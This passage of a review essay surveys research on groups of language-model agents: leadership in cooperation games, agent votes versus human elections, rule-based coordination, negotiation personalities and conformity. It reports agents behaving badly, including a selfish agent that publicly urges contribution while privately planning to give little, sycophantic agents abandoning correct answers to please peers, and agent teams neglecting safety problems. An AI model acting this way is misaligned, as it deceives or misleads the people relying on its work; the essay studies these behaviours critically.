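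Each group had one player at each of five social value angles: −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. In games without a leader, the most generous player spent about seven units of time per round on the base and the most selfish about three. The most selfish player earned an average of 10 points and the most generous 4. Even so, 81% of these groups survived all nine rounds.

Slumbers and colleagues then made one of the five players the leader. The more that player cared about others, the less often the group survived. The leader was an ordinary player with a title. Averaged over the five possible leaders, survival was about 83% when everyone knew who led, 67% when only the leader knew, and 67% when everyone except the leader knew. Groups with an openly announced leader survived only about as often as groups with no leader, and the other two arrangements did worse. The researchers conclude that having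 a recognised leader helps, but their figures are clearer evidence that it hurts when only some players know who leads.

The researchers suggest that a selfish leader urges others to maintain the base while contributing little itself. In one game, the most selfish player announced that "the Port's health comes first" and then privately planned to contribute only a minimal amount. A generous player, by contrast, already contributes nearly all it can, so making it the leader adds little. This explanation is plausible, but two such excerpts don't establish it. If it is right, the other four players should contribute more when the selfish player leads, which the researchers could check in the game records.

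Several differences between the games could explain why selfish leaders wrecked the lake but not the base:

- **Who else is in the group.** In Port of Mars, the same five players take part whoever leads. In AgentElect, a group with a fixed competitive leader also has an additional competitive fisher. With GPT-4o that leader took 35 tons per cycle, and with Gemini 65, compared with a sustainable share of 6.25.
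- **How much damage one agent can do.** A single agent can take most of the fish in one cycle. A Martian settler who contributes little can be a burden for nine rounds if the others make up for it.
- **How selfish the leader is.** The lowest angle in the leadership games was −15°, barely inside the competitive range, while AgentElect's competitive leaders went down to −45°.
- **What the leader controls.** An AgentElect leader's policy guides everyone's decisions in that cycle. In Port of Mars, a leader can only try to persuade.

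The first difference is probably the most important. Among GPT-4o's honest groups with elections, the two kinds that included a competitive candidate each survived an average of 3.9 cycles, while the kind without one survived 5.6. Competitive candidates seldom won, so much of the harm probably came from their presence rather than their leadership. Port of Mars is the better test of what leadership adds because the title moves around within the same group, but it covers only one small model.

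### Agents voting in place of people

Researchers can also compare agents' votes directly with people's. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Parisi and colleagues (2025) ran leader elections among 748 people in 187 groups of four. Members discussed a survival exercise called Lost at Sea and rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing then stood for election, and everyone ranked the members. The winner's score on a further survival task determined the group's pay. Everyone completed that task, so the researchers knew who would have been the best leader.

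Members of 88 groups could see one another's names, pronouns and chosen avatars, while members of the other 99 saw only animal aliases such as "Bear". Men and other participants did equally well on the task, but groups with visible identities elected men 65% of the time, significantly more than half, and groups with aliases did so 55% of the time. The chosen leaders scored on average 14.5% below their group's best member when identities were visible, compared with 10.7% below with aliases.

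Qian and colleagues then created an agent for each person from their demographic profile and survey answers. The agents read the human group's discussion, rated their willingness to lead and voted for a leader. They never talked to one another, so the study tests whether models vote as people do after a human discussion, not how leaders emerge among agents. The models were small versions available in April 2025. With four members per group, random choice would match the human winner 25% of the time.

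| Voters | Same winner as humans, identities visible | Same winner, aliases | Men elected, identities visible | Men elected, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 39.4% | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.6% | 35.4% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.4% | 37.4% | 57% | 73% |

The researchers describe Gemini and GPT as mirrors that reproduce human choices, including biases. They describe Claude as a mask, saying it hides the bias and picks better leaders. Gemini fits its description fairly well. GPT fits only partly, since it often picked the same winners as people but elected men in just 50% of groups with visible identities. In all three models, agents with male profiles rated themselves more willing to lead, which matches the human pattern. When the researchers removed the profiles, this difference disappeared, and no model's choices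 agreed significantly with the human winners.

Ties for the best score offer a simpler explanation for Claude's apparent fairness. With visible identities, its elected leaders scored only 2% below the best member. But in 93% of these groups, at least one man and at least one other member tied for the best score, compared with 36% of human groups. The agents' scores came from their own attempts at the task, and four agents on the same model tend to have the same knowledge. With so many equally good members, a group was unlikely to elect a poor leader. Claude also elected men in 73% of groups with aliases, more than people did in either condition, so it didn't consistently hide the bias.

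The researchers could score Claude's choices using the human members' results, which vary more, to test whether it can tell from a discussion who will do well.

### Leadership as a rule for running a discussion

A procedure can also lead a team. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) turned three leadership styles from management research into rules for when a team should keep discussing and when it should stop. A program applies these rules, so no agent has to win the others' respect.

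Each team had three agents on the same model, with different thinking styles, such as looking for counterexamples first. They answered separately, and the majority of those answers served as the first-round vote. Kwak reused the same first answers under every rule, so any later difference came from what happened after the vote. The rules worked as follows:

- **Transactional leadership** corrects work that falls short of a standard. The rule accepts an answer or sends it back for revision, and it stops once two of the three agents agree.
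- **Transformational leadership** unites people behind a shared goal. The rule announces a goal to the whole team and gives each agent a different line of reasoning to explore.
- **Situational leadership** adapts to what the team needs at the time. The rule reopens the discussion if the agents are split or their reasons conflict, and otherwise moves towards a decision.

Kwak compared these with the first-round vote and with ordinary discussion not directed by any rule. The tests covered three open models and four question sets, giving twelve combinations of model and task. One set tested common sense, one involved choosing the likelier explanation of events, one involved judging social behaviour, and the fourth mixed all three.

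With three rules, there were 36 chances to improve on the vote. Only two gains were at least five percentage points and statistically significant, and both came from the same combination, Llama 4 Scout judging social behaviour. These are its results:

| Procedure | Accuracy | Wrong first-round votes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| First-round vote | 42.7% | – |
| Ordinary discussion | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| Transactional rule | 43.0% | 0.6% |
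| Transformational rule | 48.3% | 14.0% |
| Situational rule | 51.3% | 28.5% |

The transactional rule stayed within 1.3 points of the vote in all twelve combinations. It almost always stopped after the first round, because two of the three agents already agreed. A leader who accepts the majority view requires little computation but does not improve on the vote.

### When a leader beats the vote

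Kwak explains the results by separating two effects of further discussion, recovery and breakage. Recovery is the share of wrong majority answers from the first-round vote that the leader's process corrects, and breakage is the share of right ones that it turns wrong. The accuracy of the first-round vote is p.

The vote starts out right on a share p of the questions, and the process leaves a fraction (1 − breakage) of those alone. It starts out wrong on 1 − p, and the process repairs a fraction of those equal to recovery. The final accuracy is therefore

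p × (1 − breakage) + (1 − p) × recovery

Subtracting p, the accuracy of the vote alone, leaves the leader's contribution:

gain = (1 − p) × recovery − p × breakage

The leader helps only if repairs outweigh damage, which means

(1 − p) × recovery > p × breakage

Out of every 1,000 social questions with Llama 4 Scout, the vote gets 427 right and 573 wrong. The situational rule corrects 28.5% of the wrong answers (about 163) but makes about 18% of the right ones wrong (about 77). The net gain is 86 questions, or 8.6 points, which matches the reported 8.7 apart from rounding.

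The same rule would do harm if the vote were more reliable. Pooled over all twelve combinations, situational leadership repaired 14.0% of wrong votes and damaged 4.1% of right ones. Rearranging the inequality gives the highest vote accuracy at which it still helps:

p < recovery / (recovery + breakage) = 0.140 / 0.181 ≈ 0.77

If the vote is right 92% of the time, then at these rates about 11 answers in 1,000 would change from wrong to right and about 38 from right to wrong. The recovery rate is more than three times the breakage rate, but there are so few wrong answers to correct that the team's accuracy would fall by nearly three percentage points.

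Even when the vote is unreliable, the situational rule can help only if the team is capable of finding a better answer. Gemma 4 31B was even less accurate on the social questions, where its vote was right 38.7% of the time. The rule corrected only 4% of its wrong answers and turned 8% of its right ones wrong, so accuracy fell slightly. Some questions may have no better answer. Kwak also tested moral disputes from an online forum on which the public was almost evenly divided, and further discussion corrected almost nothing.

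To help, a leader also has to produce better results than ordinary discussion among the agents. On hard mathematics problems, ordinary discussion raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 60.4% to 73.6%, while the situational rule reached only 68.0%. With Gemma, ordinary discussion scored 94.4% and the situational rule 85.6%. Agents can often find a wrong calculation by checking it, so they corrected one another without direction. This resembles the idea of leadership substitutes in management research, that able people with a clear task may not need a leader.

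Kwak tests the explanation by correlating two quantities across 24 settings: how much more often the situational rule repaired wrong votes than ordinary discussion did, and how much more accurate it was. The correlation is strong, at 0.79, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Subtracting the gain from ordinary discussion from the leader's gain gives

difference in accuracy = (1 − p) × (difference in recovery) − p × (difference in breakage)

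Recovery is therefore part of the outcome it is supposed to predict, so the two will move together unless breakage differs a lot. Recovery can also be measured only after someone has marked the answers. To use the formula, a designer would need to estimate recovery and breakage on a sample of marked questions and apply those estimates to new ones.

### What the successful rule adds

The situational rule may just be a sensible instruction to talk again after a disagreement. Kwak found that the rule's gain came mainly from reopening the discussion after a two-to-one split. Reopening it equally often but at random times worked less well, so the timing matters. Kwak defines situational leadership as essentially adapting to the team's state, which is reasonable, but the result doesn't require an agent with authority, charisma or any other quality that makes people follow a leader.

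Kwak also tested a more leader-like coordinator, a language model that chose its own messages to the team and followed no fixed rules, and it did worse. Gemma's accuracy was 5.7 to 8.3 points lower with this coordinator than with the vote on all four sets of questions. Llama's accuracy on the social questions was 6.0 points lower than with the situational rule. An agent put in charge can evidently persuade a team to abandon a correct majority answer.

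The evidence that these rules help comes from one model and one kind of question, as Kwak stresses. The right answers to those questions are human judgements about behaviour, on which people only partly agree. The evidence against a general benefit is broader, covering the other eleven combinations and the additional tests. Repeating the social questions with other weak models would show whether the gain extends beyond Llama 4 Scout.

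### Putting one agent in charge of safety

A leader can improve more than accuracy. Each agent in a team may leave a problem for another to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of agents acted less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. The teams tested less, discovered fewer problems and were less likely to fix the harm they found.

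Naming one agent as safety lead raised the team's safety score by 26.4 percentage points. This roughly closed the gap with a single agent working alone, which scored 24.1 points higher than an ordinary team. Adding a written safety document raised the gain to 31.8 points. The document alone helped modestly, apparently by making agents more cautious in general rather than by getting them to test and fix more.

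Srinivasan and colleagues then compared runs that matched on whether the agents had tested for problems, discovered them and fixed them. In this comparison, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the safety lead's advantage shrank from 26.4 to 6.4. This fits their explanation that teams neglect problems because no particular agent is responsible for them. This comparison is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers controlled which runs had a safety lead but not which runs discovered a problem.

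This is a more practical case for assigned leadership than the lake or the survival exercise, and it depends on the agent's job rather than its personality. Personality might still affect how well an agent does that job. Researchers could test this by giving the same safety role to agents prompted to be high, low or neutral in conscientiousness, and counting the problems each one finds and fixes.

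## Whether agents resolve conflict or give way

Suppose one agent wants to release a program on Friday and another wants to wait because nobody has tested the payment page. They might test the page and release the program once the page works. They might settle on Saturday and leave the page untested. Or the second agent might drop its objection. All three outcomes would count equally as successes if we measured only how often agents reach consensus, although the agents dealt with the reason for the disagreement only in the first.

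We should call a conflict resolved only if the agents address the reasons behind it, the outcome improves or satisfies both sides, and the agreement still holds when the agents have to act on it later.

### Task conflict and relationship conflict

Task conflict is disagreement about the content or outcome of the work, such as whether the payment page is safe. Relationship conflict is disagreement about personal matters, such as clashing temperaments or values. Jehn (1995), in *A multimethod examination of the benefits and detriments of intragroup conflict*, was among the early researchers to suggest that task conflict can help a group.

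The evidence that task conflict helps is mixed. *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled 30 studies and found that both task and relationship conflict were associated with worse performance. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (De Wit, 2013) pooled 116 studies covering 8,880 groups. Relationship conflict still looked harmful, but task conflict no longer had a strong negative link with performance. Task conflict looked most useful where arguments about the work didn't come with personal ones, and in studies that measured decision quality.

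Hostility may hurt some agents' work less than it hurts people's. Keluskar and colleagues found that hostile Claude teams kept meeting their coding milestones, though hostile Grok-3 teams did not.

### Agreeable sellers and the price of a deal

Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, made an early attempt to link agents' personalities to the results of a conflict. They ran 1,499 haggling conversations between a GPT-4 buyer and a GPT-4 seller, using 60 real online listings. Each agent had a random mixture of the Big Five traits and kept its ideal price private.

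Agreeableness mattered most, mainly for sellers, though its effects were mild. More agreeable sellers made larger concessions (a correlation of 0.26), got less out of the deal (−0.26), and reached agreement in fewer rounds.

Huang and Hadfi also measured how fair each price was. If s is the lowest price the seller will take, b is the highest the buyer will pay and p is the agreed price, then

fairness = (p − s)(b − p) / (b − s)²

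Suppose s is $60 and b is $100. A price of $80 scores 0.25, the maximum, while a price of $64 scores 0.09, but the two sides share $40 of gains at either price. Agreeable sellers reached slightly fairer prices, which split the gains more evenly without increasing them. When price is the only issue, agents can concede or compromise, but they can't find a deal that is better for both sides.

The prompts' wording may explain part of the result. The adjectives they use for high and low agreeableness include "generous" and "stingy", which are close to instructions about the price in a negotiation over money.

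People's personalities seem to matter less. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* describes research by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues. They found that each person performs at a similar level from one negotiation to the next, but that these scores are only minimally related to personality traits.

### People and agents in the same dispute

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people directly in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* The human data were 248 role-played conversations about a basketball jersey that a buyer had ordered online for a sick nephew. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, and the seller says the listing promised no particular player and all sales are final. They must settle five issues: the refund, whether each side removes its bad review, and whether each apologises.

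The researchers then had pairs of agents go through the same dispute, 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They drew the agents' personalities from the distribution of traits among the human participants and wrote the prompts in Huang and Hadfi's style, with three adjectives per trait.

The researchers measured three outcomes: a score for how well the agreement met a participant's priorities, whether the participant accepted an offer, and whether it stayed in the negotiation. To measure strategy, they used a language model to label what each side wrote. Proposals, concessions and statements of need counted as cooperative, threats and appeals to rules or rights as competitive, and statements of fact as neutral. They recorded how often each side used cooperative and competitive moves, and how it replied to the other side's moves.

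The shares of concessions and facts below are approximate averages of the published figures.

| Measure | People | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of own agreeableness on score | Not significant | −2.5 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| Gap in score between roles | Buyers ahead by 6 | Buyers ahead by 24 | Buyers ahead by 11 | Sellers ahead by 34 |
| Cooperative moves that met a cooperative reply | 69% | 90% | 74% | 89% |
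| Competitive moves that met a competitive reply | 35% | 13% | 26% | 49% |
| Other moves that met a competitive reply (escalation) | 23% | 11% | 17% | 42% |
| Concessions, share of all moves | 9% | 15% | 11% | 16% |
| Statements of fact, share of all moves | 22% | 20% | 2% | 3% |

No trait predicted people's scores, but agreeableness lowered agents' scores in all three models. The adjectives "generous" and "stingy" may again partly explain this. Kwon and colleagues also made apologies more important to agreeable agents, because agreeable people in the human data cared more about them. Two agents could therefore get different scores from the same agreement just because one was more agreeable. But an agent's role affected its score much more than its agreeableness did.

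The other results for people are a weak standard for judging the models. The researchers tested whether ten trait measures, five for each side, predicted nine outcomes and strategies, and about four or five of those 90 tests would look significant by chance. By my count of their tables, people showed seven significant effects, Claude seven, Gemini eleven and GPT-4o mini eighteen, though GPT-4o mini had twice as many conversations, which makes effects easier to detect. The clearest conclusion is that personality prompts affected some models more than personality affected people, and it matters much less whether a model reproduced a particular human effect.

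Two of the seven effects in humans may be a single effect. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, while people facing a neurotic partner were more likely to. Kwon and colleagues suggest that partners may have been appeasing someone volatile, but the pattern could also arise because only one side accepts the final offer when a dispute ends in a deal. If neurotic people seldom accept, their partners will appear to accept often even if they aren't appeasing them.

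The strategies are better evidence of whether the agents resolved the conflict. People usually began with what had happened, then moved to what they needed and what they could offer. GPT-4o mini and Gemini agents mostly skipped the facts and began with proposals. A deal reached that way can cover the refund and the apologies without settling whether the seller did anything wrong. Claude and GPT-4o mini agents also made concessions nearly twice as often as people did. Kwon and colleagues describe these early concessions as premature, but they didn't measure whether either side was satisfied, so the agents may simply have been quicker.

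Nor were the agents all accommodating. Claude agents were calmer than people, while GPT-4o mini agents escalated almost twice as often as people did.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also found that personality mattered in simulated hiring negotiations, where it had stronger effects than anything else the researchers varied. But in their study with real users, the AI's transparency had the strongest effects.

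### One personality in four situations

A prompt that makes an agent concede in one setting may have a different effect in another. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) tested agents with the same personality prompts in four situations: ice-breaking small talk, the jersey dispute, a group decision and a conversation with someone upset. Their partners never had personality prompts. In the group decision, the two agents had to agree which of five artworks to save first from a museum fire, starting from exactly opposite rankings.

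A judge model could most easily tell agents high in a trait from those low in it during small talk and the group decision. The differences were smaller in the dispute and the conversation with someone upset. Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret this as human-like flexibility, since people also express their traits differently in different situations. But they had no human conversations for comparison, and some situations may leave less room for a trait to show.

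Buyers still behaved very differently in the dispute depending on their agreeableness. By the last turns, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable buyers had given up less than 10%. But even large concessions usually did not end the dispute. Only 20% of the agreeable buyers' disputes ended in agreement, compared with none of the disagreeable buyers'.

The group decision ended in agreement for 90% of agreeable agents and 70% of disagreeable ones. The researchers measured concession by adding up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's first ranking. Reversing a ranking of five items gives

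4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 12

Agreeable agents moved 6 or 7 places in total, about what we'd expect if they moved halfway toward their partner's ranking. They may have been compromising, or they may have found some of their partner's arguments convincing. Since there was no correct ranking, we can't tell from the score whether the decision improved.

Every agreement rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each condition had about ten conversations. If so, the difference between 20% and 0% is two conversations, and the difference between 90% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

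### How similar are two agents that agree?

Agents often end up sounding alike even when they aren't prompted to agree. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two agents on a small Llama model debate 362 topics from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. One agent played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist, while a neutral third agent moderated. The agents' final positions had an average similarity of 0.88 after three rounds and 0.89 after seven. Reza infers that there is a strong natural pull towards consensus.

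The score is a cosine similarity. Software converts each position into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the score compares the directions of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two texts that point in the same direction score 1. But texts on the same topic tend to score fairly high even if they disagree. For example, "airport security should be abolished" and "airport security should not be abolished" share nearly all their words. One debate on film critics, which Reza presents as a case of polarisation, still ended at 0.77. An average of 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the positions would have been with no debate, or how two openly opposed positions would score.

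The agents may also have had little to disagree about. Reza didn't assign them opposite sides, and both ran on the same model. On a topic with a racist premise, nearly all the movement away from that premise came in the first round, and their positions were already very similar by then (0.86). The model's training could have led both agents away from the premise without either persuading the other.

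The personas changed the agents' self-reports more than they changed anything else Reza describes. The analyst reported more mental effort than the ethicist but the same confidence. The personas may have prompted these reports, so they are weak evidence that the agents reasoned differently.

Reza then gave both agents a contrarian persona, using a different model and 100 topics. With a neutral moderator, the similarity of their final positions varied widely. With a moderator prompted to build consensus, many more debates ended with similar positions, which fits the view that how a debate is run can matter more than the agents' personalities. But this moderator's prompts encouraged the agents to find common ground, and similar final texts don't show whether either agent had answered the other's objections.

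### Changing an answer in a logic puzzle

Logic puzzles have right answers, so researchers can use them to check whether agents agree on the correct answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents had to work out which type each character was from what the characters said.

The agents, usually three running on different models, first solved the puzzle alone. They then discussed one character at a time, and after each discussion every agent decided whether to change its answer. A majority vote settled each character's final answer, and a separate model broke ties.

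The agents' vote was completely correct on 17% of the four-character puzzles before the discussion and 69% afterwards. For eight-character puzzles, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. Agents could not have produced these gains by merely following the first-round majority, because that majority was usually wrong about part of the puzzle. However, the procedure also made each agent go through the puzzle again step by step. There was no condition in which agents did this alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reading one another's arguments.

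Wu and colleagues also argue that majorities keep agents from correcting themselves. Agents that began in a correct majority on a character finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34% of cases and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 4%. But these agents had chosen the wrong answer themselves, and may have kept it because they couldn't find the mistake rather than because others agreed with them. Jintian Zhang and colleagues' conformity rates have the same weakness, since they include agents that were already in the majority.

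Agents in the minority are a better test because they can't both keep their answer and conform to the majority. They kept a correct answer more often than they gave up a wrong one. They may have recognised which answers were correct, or they may have seldom changed any answer. To distinguish these explanations, we need to compare how often minority agents abandon right answers with how often they abandon wrong ones.

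The researchers had another model rate the soundness of the arguments to judge whether agents had good reasons for changing their answers. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while the rate for the others was mostly below 55%. This is encouraging, but a judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer more highly, so agents that follow those arguments will end up right almost by definition.

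### Is it accommodation or evidence?

One of the two main explanations for why an agent gives up its answer is that training has made it accommodating. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this to training on human ratings, which rewards helpfulness and discourages confrontation. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls the resulting behaviour sycophancy, defined as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. The other explanation is that the agent treats its peers' answers as evidence, which is often sensible.

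In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield tried to make agents less accommodating by writing prompts that promised a reward for correct answers. They borrowed the idea from research in which cash bonuses made people's answers less partisan. The number of switches from right to wrong answers did not fall. This is only weak evidence against the training explanation, because a reward promised in a prompt may not undo a habit learned in training.

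Whether an agent gives way can depend on who disagrees with it as well as on the evidence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents that answered without reasoning first adopted a wrong majority answer 16.7% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group and 7.6% when it belonged to another. When agents reasoned before answering, the effect of group identity mostly disappeared, and conformity to a majority with no group identity fell from 13.3% to 6.7%.

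That experiment used only wrong majorities, so agents that had become more stubborn in general would also have looked better. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) suggests this is a real risk, because prompts to reason step by step reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

The most useful test comes from Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions alone. On the 1,040 questions where they disagreed, the researchers asked each agent again in three separate ways, always starting from the same first answer:

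1. **No peers.** The agent reconsiders its own answer.
2. **Answers only.** The agent also sees the other agents' answers.
3. **Answers and reasons.** The agent also sees how the others reached their answers.

In the first condition, agents reconsidered their answers without any peer involved, and 37% of the answers changed. Without this control, researchers could easily count those changes as conformity or persuasion. Of the answers that agents kept after reconsidering, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw only the answers.

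The next comparison, which bears on whether agents weigh reasons, is between agents that started with the right answer and agents that started with a wrong one but had at least one peer with the right one. The rates are adjusted for how many peers shared the agent's first answer.

| What the agent saw | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
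| Answers only | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Answers and reasons | 32.1% | 40.4% |

Agents were more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, so they weren't giving way blindly. But adding reasons to the answers raised both rates by seven to eight percentage points, so agents switched more often without getting better at choosing when to switch.

Exchanging reasons did not make the group's majority vote more accurate either. The vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or had read one another's reasons, and reading the reasons used 57% more tokens.

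Hao and colleagues also showed agents a wrong answer from a single peer, using questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when it appeared alone, 78% when it came with general text that didn't solve the problem, and 87% when it came with a plausible but mistaken argument. GPT-4o seems to be persuaded by text that merely resembles reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, was less likely to switch when it saw the general text than when it saw a simple assertion that the answer was correct. All three models tested adopted the wrong answer more often with the plausible argument than with the general text, which suggests that they judge arguments poorly, in addition to any tendency to agree.

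A prompt to think independently, given to the agents most likely to switch, made both harmful and helpful switches less common and didn't detectably improve accuracy.

A fuller version of the test would separate accommodation from poor judgement. Researchers could show agents valid and invalid arguments of the same length, presented either as a teammate's opinion or as anonymous notes. An agent that weighs evidence should switch more often for the valid arguments, whoever wrote them. An accommodating agent should switch more often for a teammate, even when the argument is invalid. An agent that judges arguments poorly should switch about equally often in all four cases. Running the same test on a model before and after its training as an assistant would show whether that training causes accommodation.

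The researchers could also remove the discussion from the agents' memory, leave only the facts and arguments it produced, and ask each agent privately for its answer. An agent that had merely given way should often return to its first answer. Negotiations may have no right answer, so for those the researchers could give both sides a later task that depends on keeping the deal and see whether the dispute starts again.

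## What it takes to show that a group of agents behaves like a human group

Researchers have called agents' behaviour human-like on very different evidence, from a few lines of Minecraft chat to statistics on hundreds of conversations. It helps to separate four standards, each harder to meet than the one before:

1. The transcript looks familiar. A reader recognises something that happens in human groups, such as one member hurrying the others along.
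2. A trait or a circumstance shifts behaviour in the expected direction. Agreeable agents concede more than disagreeable ones, for example, if agreeable people do.
3. The results match human data in size and spread. The effect is about as large as in people, and agents differ from one another about as much as people do.
4. The same cause is at work. If people give way because they fear rejection, something equivalent has to make the agents give way.

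Most reports of emergent leaders and mediators meet only the first standard. In the museum-fire decision that Han, Kwon and Gratch studied, highly extraverted agents reached agreement in 80% of cases and introverted ones in 40%. Comparing this result with human data would be a better test than intuition, even if its direction is what most of us would expect. In the jersey dispute, agreeableness lowered agents' scores but had no significant effect on people's.

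### Conformity against the four standards

Conformity easily meets the first standard. The strong agent that gave up its correct answer in the debate about the key looks a lot like one of Asch's volunteers.

It partly meets the second. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open models answered questions they had already got right alone, this time after seeing seven scripted peers give the same wrong answer. Some prompts also put the model and its peers into groups, sometimes with meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The human figures below come from Asch and from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

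| Who gave the wrong answer | People who conformed | Models that conformed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no groups mentioned | 32% | 13.3% |
| Everyone, all from the subject's own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Everyone, all from another group | 8% | 7.6% |
| Everyone but one, who was right | 5.5% | 14.1% |

The group labels shifted models in the same direction as they shift people. Models also conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, just as people conform more when the lines are closer in length.

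The sizes of the effects differ, though. A majority from one's own group raised conformity by 26 percentage points in people and about 3.5 in models. In the last row, even the direction doesn't match, since one ally nearly eliminated conformity in people but made no difference to the models' average. The four largest models conformed slightly less with an ally, while the smaller ones mostly kept following the wrong answer until the peers giving it were nearly outnumbered.

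Newer models don't fit the human pattern much better. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model filled in a blank 100 times, as in "the ____ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". The researchers then told it that the other participants had all picked a word it had used less often, and gave it a choice of words.

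When the model often used that word itself, a single other participant raised the word's share of the choices by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. When the word was far in meaning from the model's favourite, even ten participants produced no shift. Asch's volunteers did roughly the reverse, sometimes choosing a line that was plainly wrong. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives their error rates as 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three. In both cases, adding participants eventually stopped making a difference, after about three for the volunteers and five for the models.

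Variation between individuals is a further problem. Facing a majority of three, some volunteers went along with it in one of 12 trials and others in all 12. The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* ran at temperature 0, so copies of one model would nearly always respond alike. The variation in that study is between different models. When no groups were mentioned, Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

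### Whether agents conform for the same reason

People's reasons for conforming include treating others' answers as evidence (informational influence) and wanting to fit in (normative influence). Agents could easily conform for the first reason, since reading an answer gives them information. It is harder to show that they want to fit in.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to isolate normative conformity with a question that has no right answer, whether to display an apple or a banana. They gave each model a private preference and told it that other people preferred the other fruit. Four of six models conformed more when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 didn't react to a named ballot, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Publicity and evaluation also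 increase conformity in people.

This is good evidence that social cues affect models even when peers offer no information. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the agent has no job to lose and even its preference in fruit came from the prompt. A model that predicts what an employee would do in that meeting would also vote the same way.

Bito and colleagues also compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B with and without the sentence about named ballots, and with and without a sentence saying that the peers had inspected the room. The two sentences pushed the activity in different directions in the earlier layers, which they interpret as a sign of separate mechanisms. But any two sentences about different things would probably do that. A better test would be whether artificially adding either direction to the model's activity changes its vote.

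Asking the agents to explain their behavior does not help. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) points out that when GPT-4 explains its conformity as "Bayesian reasoning", it is probably echoing scientific text from its training.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou go further and hold that social pressure has no meaningful analogue in language models. But *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) proposes one, in which a trained tendency to agree takes the place of wanting to fit in. Even if that is right, a habit of pleasing users and a fear of being left out of a group are different causes and may need different remedies.

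### Leaders and their pronouns

A few studies compare whole groups of agents with recorded human groups. *Are Human Interactions Replicable by Generative Agents?* (Deng and Mihalcea, 2025) makes the cleanest comparison for leadership. It copies an experiment in which 41 four-person groups, each with an appointed leader, ranked ways to improve a company's customer service. The human leaders said "we" more and "I" less than the other members did, a habit people can't consciously control for long.

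Deng and Mihalcea ran 41 groups of agents on each of 14 models, using four common persona prompts. The table compares people with GPT-4o under one of these prompts, as a percentage of all words:

| Words | Human leaders | Other people | GPT-4o leaders | Other GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" | 4.30 | 5.60 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| "We", "us" | 2.10 | 1.60 | 2.54 | 2.43 |
| All pronouns | 19.80 | 20.80 | 6.80 | 6.89 |

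Both GPT-4o differences are in the same direction as the human ones, but they are about a fifth as large and not statistically significant. Across all the models and prompts, agents had 112 chances to reproduce one of the two patterns and did so eight times. No combination of model and prompt reproduced both. All the Llama models reversed the pattern for "I". Giving GPT-4o agents time to reflect and plan didn't help.

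Several models could describe the pattern but did not reproduce it. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered in all six versions of a quiz that subordinates use "I" more often, but the subordinates it played never used "I" significantly more often.

The bottom row suggests that part of the failure isn't about leadership. The agents used about a third as many pronouns as people did because their messages read more like memos than conversation. They also took turns in a fixed order, while the human leaders spoke two thirds more words than their teammates. The test would be fairer if agents could interrupt each other with short messages. The models are also old by now, so the result shows only that those agents didn't talk like human leaders and followers, and newer ones need testing.

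### Dungeons and Dragons

*Personas in Groups* compares agents with people playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out characters and make up a story together. Its baseline is 985 human games. The researchers simulated seven of them with agents, using the same characters, opening scene and order of turns. These games had five to seven players and lasted from 69 to 502 turns.

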